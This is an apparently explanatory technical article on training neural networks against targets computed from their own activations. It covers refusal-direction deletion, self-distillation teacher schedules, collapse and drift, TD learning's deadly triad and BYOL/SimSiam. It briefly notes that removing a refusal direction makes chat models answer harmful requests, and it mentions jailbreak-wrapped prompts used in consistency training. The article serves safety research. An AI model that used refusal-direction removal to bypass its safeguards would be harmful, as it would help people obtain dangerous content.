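# Training a model on targets computed from its own activations

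## What does it mean for a model to supply its own training target?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs come close to a target. The target usually comes from outside the network, as when a person labels a photograph or a program checks the answer to a sum. A self-computed target comes from the activations or outputs of the network being trained, or of an earlier copy of it. Image models that learn without labels often use such targets, and developers of language models now use them too, for reasoning and safety.

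In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) train chat models to refuse harmful requests. They run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the model, average its internal state over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector, called the "refusal direction", tracks refusal. On some of the harmful requests, they delete this vector from the model's internal state and train the model to refuse anyway. The vector changes as training changes the weights, so they recompute it every four training steps.

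The model learns to write refusals from a dataset, but the refusal direction is computed from the model's own activations. After enough training, the same subtraction might yield a vector that represents something other than refusal, and this change could not be detected from the subtraction alone.

### Activations, directions and probes

A network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer, called activations or hidden states. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has an activation at every layer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example.

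A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The usual recipe is a difference of means. For layer $l$, with $h^{(l)}(x)$ as the activation on the last token of request $x$,

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

If activations average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the direction is the difference, (2, 0). Deleting that direction from an activation of (4, 2) removes the component along it, (4, 0), and leaves (0, 2).

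The formula returns a vector for any two sets of prompts, so it is only a hypothesis that the vector is a "refusal direction" until someone tests it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes many candidate vectors and keeps the one that does best on two tests. Adding the vector should make the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones.

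Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between (2, 0) and (1, 1) is about 0.71.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adds an offset, and converts the result into a probability. With weights (1, 0) and an offset of −2, the activation (4, 2) scores 0.88 and (1, 1) scores 0.27. Larger probes don't always do better. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared a linear probe with seven small neural networks at predicting the reward a response would earn. None of the seven matched the linear probe's correlation of 0.83, although two had a slightly lower average error.

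### Students, teachers and the distance between them

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student, so training is useful only if the two sometimes compute different things. In on-policy self-distillation, for example, the student writes an answer to a problem. The same model, with the worked solution added to its prompt, then acts as the teacher and assigns its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, describes such a teacher as better informed than the student but no stronger.

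The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\big[\log q(v) - \log p(v)\big]$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student assigns each 0.5. The divergence is about 0.19, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The gradient on the student's raw score for a token is proportional to $p(v) - q(v)$, which is −0.3 for "yes", so a training step raises that score.

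When the teacher's distribution comes first, as above (the "forward" KL), the loss is large if the student gives very low probability to any answer that is likely under the teacher. With the order reversed, the loss pushes the student towards one of the teacher's high-probability answers and penalizes it little for dropping the others.

When teacher and student share weights, a stop-gradient makes the loss pull the student's output toward the teacher's and not the reverse. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, describe it as treating the target as a constant. Suppose a network outputs 1 for one crop of a photograph and 3 for another, and the loss is the squared difference. Without a stop-gradient, training pushes the 1 up and the 3 down, and they may meet at 2. With a stop-gradient on the 3, the gradient acts only through the 1. But the update that raises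 this output will usually change the other one too, because the same weights produce both. A stop-gradient therefore fixes the target only within each gradient calculation.

A moving average makes the target change more slowly during training. After each step, the teacher's weights $\phi$ move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the student's weights $\theta$. If a weight is 10 in the teacher and 20 in the student, and $\alpha$ is 0.04, the teacher's new weight is 10.4. At that rate, an old teacher's contribution halves in about 17 steps. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) starts training its image model, BYOL, with $\alpha$ at 0.004, and at that rate halving would take about 173 steps.

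### The general loss

Most training on self-computed targets minimises some version of one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x),\ \mathrm{sg}[\,T_\phi(x, c)\,]\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the student's output on input $x$. A network with weights $\phi$ computes the target $T$ from the same input, often with extra context $c$ that the student does not receive. The distance $d$ may be a KL divergence or a squared difference, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training inputs, and sg marks the stop-gradient. In on-policy self-distillation, $f$ and $T$ are next-token distributions, and $c$ is a worked solution or feedback on the answer. In Chen and He's image model, $f$ and $T$ are features of two crops of one picture, and $\phi$ is $\theta$.

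Some methods fit this pattern only loosely. When Yu and colleagues delete the refusal direction, the self-computed vector changes the activations inside $f_\theta$, while $T$ remains a refusal from the dataset. When a probe supplies a reward, training raises the probe's score rather than moving it toward a target value, so the loss is the negative of the average score. In both cases, it still matters which weights produced the vector or the score.

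There are four common rules for $\phi$ at training step $t$:

- frozen: $\phi_t = \theta_0$, the weights at the start of training
- averaged: $\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t$
- refreshed: $\phi_t = \theta_t$ at every $M$-th step, and $\phi_t = \phi_{t-1}$ in between
- live: $\phi_t = \theta_t$ at every step

Live and frozen teachers are special cases of the averaging and refresh rules. The teacher is live if $\alpha = 1$ or $M = 1$, and frozen if $\alpha = 0$ or $M$ is longer than the training run.

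With a frozen teacher, mistakes that the student picks up during training cannot enter the weights behind the target. Neither can its improvements. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, found that a frozen teacher favoured ending a wrong answer over reconsidering it, while their student grew more inclined to reconsider. The gap between the two widened as training went on. (This constancy has nothing to do with the stop-gradient. All four rules use a stop-gradient, and only one of them freezes the weights.)

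An averaged teacher changes gradually, so a brief fault in the student affects it only slightly, but a lasting fault eventually affects it too. A refreshed teacher stays fixed between copies, and *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of its stability to these "isolation periods". However, each copy reproduces the whole student, including any faults it has at that step.

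A live teacher has no lag, so there is no older state to pull the student back. If it also receives the same input as the student and applies the same computation, its output equals the student's, $p(v) - q(v)$ is zero for every token, and the student doesn't change. The student can learn from a live teacher only if there is some asymmetry between them, such as a different crop, an extra layer on one side, or a solution in the prompt. The kind of asymmetry may matter a lot. Guo and colleagues had to stop their live run after a few steps because the model's responses grew without limit, whereas Yin and colleagues got better results from a live teacher than from frozen, averaged or refreshed ones. Yin's teacher had a verified solution in its prompt, while Guo's had feedback derived from the student's own attempts. This difference is a plausible explanation for the results, but not an established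 one, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

### Sorting the methods

Three properties distinguish the methods better than their names do: whether the target is a vector, a distribution, a label or a reward; which weights produce it; and what information comes from outside the model.

DeepCluster, which Grill and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of BYOL, sorts images into clusters using features from an earlier version of the network, then trains the network to predict each image's cluster. Mean Teacher, another forerunner, trains the network to match the class probabilities of an averaged teacher and adds an ordinary classification loss on a small set of labelled images.

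*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines consistency training as training a language model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a version that works on activations. It pairs a clean prompt with a "wrapped" one that adds, for example, a flattering hint or a jailbreak, and uses the model's own activations on the clean prompt as the target.

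In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a self-computed target to limit how much fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along the refusal direction. They record how far each training token's activation extends along that direction before fine-tuning, then penalise departures from that value during fine-tuning.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe readings as the reward for reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write useful practice tasks and scores each task with a probe on a frozen copy of that model. Because the copy is frozen, the model in training cannot raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

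| Family | Target | Weights behind the target | Information from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature prediction (Grill and colleagues; Chen and He) | Vector: features of another view of the same image | Averaged; live | Choice of crops and distortions |
| Cluster prediction (DeepCluster) | Label: the image's cluster | Earlier version, refreshed | Images, plus precautions against trivial clusters |
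| Mean Teacher | Distribution over classes | Averaged | Labels for some images |
| On-policy self-distillation (Yin and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | Distribution over next tokens | All four rules occur | Verified solutions, or feedback on answers |
| Activation consistency | Vector: activations on the clean prompt | Live, in at least one implementation | Pairing of clean and wrapped prompts |
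| Refusal directions (Yu and colleagues; Xie and colleagues; Du and colleagues) | Vector to delete, or a position along it to preserve | Refreshed; frozen; frozen | Sets of harmful and harmless requests, written answers |
| Probe scores (*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*; *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*) | Reward, or an estimate of reward | Frozen copy; live model with a refitted probe | Labels or rewards used to fit the probe |

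The last column is the easiest to overlook. Grill and colleagues tried a method similar to Mean Teacher without the classification loss, and it collapsed, so Mean Teacher's few labels were helping to prevent collapse. Outside information also varies in what it can correct. A verified solution gives direct evidence of whether an answer is right, whereas a pair of prompts indicates only that two answers should agree.

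### Drift, collapse and circularity

People who worry about self-computed targets usually have one of three concerns, each with a different remedy.

Drift is a gradual change in what the target encodes or trains the model to do. It can be useful, as when an averaged teacher improves along with its student. It also happens in training that has no self-computed target. Du and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, recomputed the refusal direction at intervals, and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The similarity fell in all three models, and the largest shift came within the first pass through the data. The models imitated answers from a fixed dataset, so the training was not circular. Fine-tuning of this kind also improved the models' reasoning, so their outputs had almost certainly not collapsed.

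It is less clear how much drift to expect, since reinforcement learning evidently doesn't rotate directions by a consistent amount. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a direction for separating reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning, and found an average cosine of only 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. Extracting the direction with a trained probe gave almost the same figure, so the extraction method probably doesn't explain the drift. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) mentions a preliminary run in which a safety direction kept a cosine of at least 0.999 after reinforcement learning. The activations of those models had also barely moved, so the paper sets the run aside.

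A low cosine between the old direction and a newly measured one is also inconclusive on its own. If training rotates the whole activation space, the new direction will differ from the old one but still represent the same concept, while the old direction no longer does.

Collapse is a loss of variety in a model's representations or outputs. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer for every input. Chen and He caused this extreme case by removing the stop-gradient from their image model. The loss quickly reached its minimum, the features became constant, and accuracy on a thousand-class test fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level. In language models, collapse is usually partial. Robert and Qader define it as a progressive narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce.

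Collapse can occur even when the target is fixed and the model does not compute it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, correct final answers are rewarded by a program that never changes and was not derived from the model. Robert and Qader explain that each update that favours one correct solution also lowers the probability of other, equally correct ones, which can disappear over many updates.

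Guo and colleagues use the word "collapse" more loosely. They call it "reference collapse" when a teacher follows the student so closely that it no longer corrects the student. In their runs, responses typically kept getting longer and more random, which is closer to harmful drift than to a loss of variety.

Circularity means that a target, or the test of success, depends only on what the model already computes and so cannot correct it. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a mushroom as edible. Consistency training takes the model's answer to the plain question as the target and teaches the model to repeat it when the user adds an opinion. The target does not drift, because a frozen copy supplies it, and the answers do not collapse into one, because questions about other mushrooms still get different answers. But the loss reaches zero without correcting the mistake, and the model now repeats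 it even when a user correctly objects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) finds the same weakness when the fault is in the model's behaviour rather than its factual knowledge.

Evaluation can be circular even when the training target is sound. If a probe supplied the reward during training, a higher score from the same probe afterwards is poor evidence that the model behaves better.

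Most real cases are only partly circular. A verified solution in the teacher's prompt comes from outside the model, but the model itself computes the teacher's probabilities from that solution, so they reflect any flaws in how it reasons from a known answer.

### Retraining on self-generated text

Related research studies models that train on text written by earlier models. One model writes documents or answers, somebody collects them into a dataset, and the next model trains on that dataset. Much of the public worry about "model collapse" comes from this setting, and not all of it applies to a model trained on targets computed from its own activations.

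A dataset contains samples, whereas a distillation target contains probabilities. If a model would give a certain correct answer once in a million attempts, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and the next model can't learn it from them. Robert and Qader attribute model collapse to this finite sampling, in which rare but valid outputs disappear first and the rest converge over further generations. A full next-token distribution still includes the rare options at each position, though some implementations, such as that of Guo and colleagues, keep only the most probable tokens. A dataset also stays fixed during training, so people can inspect it, filter it or mix in human writing, whereas a live or averaged teacher changes at every step.

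Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested the dataset loop on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued training on them. When it wrote without a prompt, its average score on six benchmarks fell steadily but slightly, from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller version and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger. Further training on human-written text improved the smaller model, which suggests that the generated text caused the decline. The diversity of that text did not consistently predict the decline.

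Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether personality traits grow in such a loop. They gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, had them generate text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the process. The trait mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met their criterion for growth, a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later.

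Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, once Roe and colleagues let the weights carry over from one cycle to the next. They trained the model with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, and always took the favoured response from the most recent checkpoint. When each cycle started again from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. One combination of settings still produced growth, but it stopped after the second cycle.

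## When does a small error in the target grow?

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, it mattered whether weights carried over from one training cycle to the next. A toy model with one number for the student and one for the teacher shows a possible reason.

### A one-number model

This model is only an illustration, with settings picked for easy arithmetic. The student is a number $\theta$ and the teacher is a number $\phi$. The target is the teacher's value plus a constant offset $b$. At each step, the student closes a fraction $\eta$ of its distance to the target, and the teacher closes a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance to the student:

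$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\phi_t + b - \theta_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \phi_t)$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap $g = \theta - \phi$:

$$g_{t+1} = (1-\eta-\alpha)\,g_t + \eta b$$

The gap stops changing when it reaches $\eta b/(\eta+\alpha)$. From then on the teacher moves by $\alpha$ times the gap at every step, and the student moves at the same speed:

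$$g^* = \frac{\eta b}{\eta+\alpha}, \qquad \text{speed} = \frac{\alpha\eta b}{\eta+\alpha}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $b = 1$, the gap settles at about 0.71, and both numbers keep rising indefinitely by about 0.029 per step because the target is always one unit above the teacher and the teacher keeps moving toward the student. (If the teacher updates just after the student instead of at the same time, the rate is 0.0294 instead of 0.0286.) With a live teacher, $\phi$ equals $\theta$ at every step, so the rate is $\eta b$, or 0.1.

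The table gives the student's value after 300 steps, with both numbers starting at zero. In the last column, the offset lasts only for the first ten steps.

| Teacher | Offset throughout | Offset for ten steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.0 | 0 |
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 9.1 | 0.29 |
| Live | 30 | 1.0 |

With a refreshed teacher, the student gains almost one unit per copy, and 300 steps contain six copies. The total is lower than with the averaged teacher because of the settings. Refreshing the teacher every 34 steps would give the same speed as this averaged teacher.

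The last column shows how each loop responds to a brief fault. With a frozen teacher, the student's error returns to zero. With a live or averaged teacher, the error added by the fault remains, because nothing in the loop records where training began. With a refreshed teacher, the result depends on when the fault occurs. If the ten faulty steps come just after a copy, the student has 40 steps to recover before the next copy. If they come just before a copy, the teacher copies an error of 0.65, which then persists.

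### Adding an anchor

Now add a pull of strength $\lambda$ toward a fixed point at zero, by subtracting $\lambda\theta_t$ from the student's update. In a real network, this might be a penalty for moving away from the original weights. With any teacher that follows the student, the two can come to rest only where they are equal, which leaves $\eta b = \lambda\theta$. The resting point is

$$\theta^* = \frac{\eta b}{\lambda}$$

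A student that starts at zero climbs toward this value without passing it, as long as $\eta+\lambda$ is less than 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the value is 10. After 300 steps the student is at 9.5 with the live teacher, 5.8 with the averaged one and 4.3 with the refreshed one, and all three are still approaching 10. A slow teacher therefore only delays the student's approach to the limit set by the anchor. A frozen teacher is already an anchor, and adding this one lowers the student's final value only from 1 to 0.91.

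In these equations, $b$ could be an error, but it could equally be what a verified solution adds to the teacher's answers. In that case, a student that reaches 30 has learned far more than one that stops at 1. The same movement lets errors accumulate and lets the model improve, so an anchor limits both. This is one reason experiments with language models can favour different teacher schedules. Real knowledge would probably not give a constant offset, though, because the solution adds less as the student gets better at solving the problem alone.

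### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning ran into this problem long before language models did. An agent moves between states and collects rewards, and the value of a state is the total future reward it can expect from there. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values without waiting for all of those rewards to arrive. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it shifts the estimate $V(s)$ toward

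$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

In TD learning, the reward comes from the environment, but $V(s')$ is the learner's own estimate. Building a target from existing estimates is called bootstrapping. TD learning also puts a stop-gradient on the target.

Discounting acts as a built-in anchor that limits how far the error grows. If a single state always leads back to itself and its target contains a constant error $b$, the error $V$ in the value estimate changes by $\eta b - \eta(1-\gamma)V$ at each step. This is the live one-number model with $\lambda = \eta(1-\gamma)$, and the error settles at $b/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the target becomes an error of 10 in the value.

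That protection can fail when states share weights. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which two states have the estimated values $w$ and $2w$. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the right answer is $w = 0$. If training uses only the move from the first state to the second, the update is

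$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \big[1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1/2, the bracket is less than 1 and $w$ shrinks to zero. At 1/2, $w$ stays constant. Above 1/2, $w$ grows without limit from any starting point except zero, and a smaller learning rate only slows the growth. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting value of 10, $w$ goes to 10.98, then 12.06, and passes 1,000 within 50 updates.

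The offset in the one-number model was constant, so the student moved at a steady speed. Here the offset is $(2\gamma-1)w$, which is proportional to the error, so the error grows exponentially. The anchor bound assumed a constant offset and no longer holds. A pull toward zero now shrinks the error only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\eta(2\gamma-1)$, which is 0.098 with these numbers. A weaker pull slows the error's growth but does not bound it.

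### The deadly triad

The example diverges because of three conditions acting together: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Researchers call the combination the "deadly triad".

Function approximation means that states share weights instead of each having its own stored number. With separate numbers, raising the first state's value would not change the second state's value, so the target would stay fixed. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the reward that followed, which is zero, and $w$ would fall to zero.

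Data are off-policy when they don't match how often the behaviour being evaluated would visit each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) completes the example by having the second state lead back to itself. Each update on the second state multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\eta(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks it. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the shrinkage is so small that it takes about 25 of these updates to undo one on the first state. An agent that follows the process gets far more than 25, because it passes through the first state once and then stays in the second. If 99% of the data come from the first state, as in the lecture note, the estimate moves away from the correct value of zero. With equal numbers of updates on the two states, $w$ diverges when $\gamma$ is above 5/6.

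*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning to explain two well-known results from the 1990s. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, succeeded with the first two while learning from its own games. Baird's six-state example had all three, and its weights grew without bound. The survey's conclusion that any two of the three are safe together is too strong for neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points to a case of divergence with on-policy data, and the standard guarantee for on-policy TD learning covers only estimates that are linear in the weights.

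*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to the fact that bootstrapping methods usually don't minimise any fixed objective. A temporal-difference (TD) loss can be small at every step even as the target it is measured against diverges, whereas an ordinary loss can't keep falling while the weights diverge from its minimum.

On-policy self-distillation meets two of the three conditions, since the teacher and student share weights and the target comes from the model. It largely avoids the third because the student trains on answers it has just written. This is mildly reassuring, but the guarantee for the linear case doesn't extend to a language model.

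### Target networks

Q-learning is a form of TD learning that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games, estimates these values with a neural network and trains on stored past play, so it meets all three conditions of the triad.

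DQN computes its targets with a separate "target network", a refreshed teacher in this report's terms. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when one network supplies both the prediction and the target, each update changes both, and the change in the target can cancel or exceed the correction to the prediction. A delayed copy of the network keeps the target fixed while the prediction moves toward it.

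In the example with values $w$ and $2w$, a target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a refresh every 50 updates, $w$ approaches 1.98 times the value in the copy, so it nearly doubles between refreshes. If the target were computed from the current $w$ instead, $w$ would grow about 107-fold over the same 50 updates. No refresh period can prevent the divergence, because even a student that matches each frozen target perfectly ends up 1.98 times as far from zero as the copy.

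The same reasoning indicates when delaying target updates could help. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, studies Q-learning with linear estimates for refresh periods ranging from copying the target at every update to fitting each frozen target completely before the next copy. Lee proves that if fitting each target completely contracts errors, then with a suitable step size the method converges to the exact solution for every sufficiently long period, and also for every sufficiently slow moving average. Convergence follows no general order for the periods in between, so a longer delay isn't always safer.

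In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) analyse temporal difference (TD) learning with nonlinear estimates and off-policy data. They find that a target network does not affect eventual stability if the step size shrinks toward zero during training. If the step size stays above zero, as it often does in practice, using a target network with a well-tuned refresh period can make training converge where plain TD learning is unstable. The proof assumes regularity conditions on the network that are hard to check in a large one.

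### How often values diverge in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate beyond that "soft divergence".

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs where a single network computed its own targets, and target networks reduced it substantially. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example showed the same pattern when given one more trainable parameter, with values that exploded and then converged to zero. So an unstable toy model may overstate the danger for a network with many weights.

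Runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse, even when the values later recovered. Some runs with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

The experiments also varied each part of the triad. Adding up ten real rewards before bootstrapping, instead of one, cut soft divergence under plain Q-learning from 94% of runs to 21%. This puts more outside information in the target and gives less weight to the learner's own estimate. Sampling surprising transitions more often made the data more off-policy and raised the rate from 52% to 77%. The authors expected larger networks to behave more like separate stored values and so diverge less, but soft divergence rose from 53% in small networks to 67% in larger ones.

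Part of the instability comes from targets that are too high on average, which amounts to a positive $b$ at every step. Estimates contain random errors, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select an action whose error is positive. Using one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it reduces this bias. Soft divergence fell from 61% to 33% when the network in training did the evaluating, and was about 10% when the delayed copy did.

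Runaway values still occur when developers scale up. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained simulated robots with unusually wide value networks, no normalisation and several updates per step of experience. On a walking task with four updates per step, they stopped 31 of 64 runs because the loss or the values exploded. The 64 runs differed only in their random seed. With networks of standard width, none of 24 runs exploded on the same task even with 16 updates per step, although those runs lasted half as long.

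Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, prevented the explosions. In 32 matched pairs, 17 of the runs without it exploded, and none of the runs with it did. But in the pairs where neither run exploded, the normalised run earned about a third as much reward as the unnormalised one.

Less than a fifth of the way through training, Bu and colleagues could also rank fairly well which runs would explode soonest by how fast their values had risen. At that point, the values in runs that later exploded were typically still less than a hundredth of their final level. The growth slowed over time, unlike the clean exponential in the two-state example, so extending the early trend predicted explosions far too soon. On another task, the value networks collapsed without runaway growth. More than three quarters of their units went inactive, yet the values stayed bounded and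 the agent kept improving.

### What the one-number model leaves out

Real targets are noisy, so suppose the offset is random at each step, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With a live teacher, the student wanders, and after 300 steps its typical distance from zero is about 1.7, compared with 30 for a constant offset. With a frozen teacher, it stays around 0.2. Random errors therefore accumulate much more slowly than systematic ones, but a method can make random errors systematic, as Q-learning does by always picking the highest estimate.

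Real networks also have many dimensions, where a pull toward zero can do harm. In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter (2022) construct a process with three states and two weights where, for some distributions of training data, the learned values are never better than guessing zero everywhere, whatever the strength of the pull. They agree that such a pull appears to fix the standard examples of the triad.

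For other distributions, a small pull increases the error. The TD solution divides by quantities that feedback can make negative. Strengthening the pull raises a negative quantity through zero, and as it approaches zero the solution grows without bound. In one case this happens at a strength of about 0.063. A stronger pull avoids this problem but can flatten the estimates until they are useless. Manek and Kolter found similar behaviour in a small neural network, so the problem isn't confined to linear estimates.

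Finally, unlike a value in the one-number model, an activation can change meaning during training. If training rotates the activation space so that the refusal direction moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), an anchor that holds activations to the old direction resists a harmless change. A training method that keeps deleting the (2, 0) direction removes whatever the first coordinate now represents.

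## Why does a network that predicts its own features not collapse to a constant?

A temporal-difference target always contains a reward, which comes from outside the network. Image networks that learn without labels have no comparable outside signal. Training takes two crops of one photograph, randomly alters their colours, and pushes the features of one crop toward the features of the other. A network that outputs the same vector for every image has zero loss, but its features are useless.

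Earlier methods ruled out the constant solution directly. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR push the features of different images apart, and the clustering method SwAV forces images to spread evenly across clusters. Grill and colleagues dropped both precautions in BYOL and still got better features than SimCLR. Chen and He then removed the averaged teacher as well in SimSiam. A constant output still minimizes the loss in both methods, but training doesn't converge to it.

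### How BYOL and SimSiam work

The BYOL student has three parts. An encoder computes the features that people will use later, a smaller projector compresses them, and a small predictor guesses the teacher's output. The teacher has an encoder and a projector but no predictor. One training step goes like this:

1. Take two random crops of a photograph, $v$ and $v'$.
2. Pass $v$ through the student's encoder and projector to get $z$, then through its predictor to get $q(z)$.
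3. Pass $v'$ through the teacher to get $z'$.
4. Rescale $q(z)$ and $z'$ to length 1 and compute the squared distance between them.
5. Swap the crops, repeat, and add the two losses.
6. Update the student by gradient descent, then move the teacher's weights a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the student's.

For one ordering of the crops, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \frac{q(z)}{\|q(z)\|} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right] \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\big(q(z), z'\big)$$

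It depends only on the angle between the two vectors. After training, only the encoder is useful, and everything else can go.

SimSiam follows nearly the same recipe with a live teacher, and keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient.

Both papers evaluate the features by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The dataset has a thousand classes, so random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

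| Method | Target | Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Fixed random network | Yes | 18.8% |
| BYOL | Averaged, $\alpha$ starting at 0.001 | Yes | 69.8% |
| BYOL | Averaged, $\alpha$ starting at 0.01 | Yes | 72.5% |
| BYOL | Averaged, $\alpha$ starting at 0.1 | Yes | 68.4% |
| BYOL | Averaged, $\alpha$ starting at 0.01 | No | 0.2% |
| BYOL | Live | Yes | 0.3% |
| BYOL | Live | Yes, with a higher learning rate | 66.5% |
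| SimSiam | Live | Yes | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | Live | No | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Live, without stop-gradient | Yes | 0.1% |

The BYOL runs lasted 300 passes through the data and the SimSiam runs 100, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

BYOL fails with a live teacher, while SimSiam, which has almost the same setup, works. The predictor's learning rate explains most of the gap, since raising it increased BYOL's accuracy from 0.3% to 66.5%. When Grill and colleagues also raised the projector's learning rate, accuracy reached only about 25%. So an averaged teacher is not essential, but the predictor has to learn fast enough to track changes in its input features.

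Low accuracy does not always mean collapse. Chen and He also froze the predictor at its random starting weights and got 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, whereas a collapsed network has almost no loss. To detect collapse, they measured how much each output number varies across images after scaling each output vector to length 1. With $d$ outputs, this spread is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ when the vectors point in all directions and zero when they are constant. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch of images, cut accuracy to 34.6% without causing collapse.

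Without the predictor, the stop-gradient does nothing useful. Each half of the loss then pulls one crop's output toward the other's, and together the halves have the same effect as half the loss without a stop-gradient.

### Why predicting a random network helps

In the table, a student trained to predict the features of a fixed random network scores 18.8%, although those features score only 1.4% themselves.

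A random target network still responds differently to different photographs, so a student that output a constant would have a large error. The student also receives a different crop from the one used to produce the target. It can predict only the part of the target that the two crops share, which depends more on what the photograph shows than on where the crop fell. This plausibly explains the gain, although the experiment doesn't isolate it.

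Grill and colleagues started from this result. If a student can improve on its teacher, it can serve as the next teacher, and the process can repeat. BYOL does this gradually by making the teacher's weights a moving average of the student's.

One suggested explanation for why the process should not slide back to a constant is that the student can't reduce its error by discarding information, as long as the teacher's outputs vary and the predictor is close to optimal. Suppose the teacher outputs 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. If the student's features separate cats from dogs, a good predictor can get both right. If the student outputs a constant, the predictor's best single guess is 2, and the average squared error is 1. If gradients also flowed through the teacher, training could remove this error by moving both of the teacher's outputs to 2.

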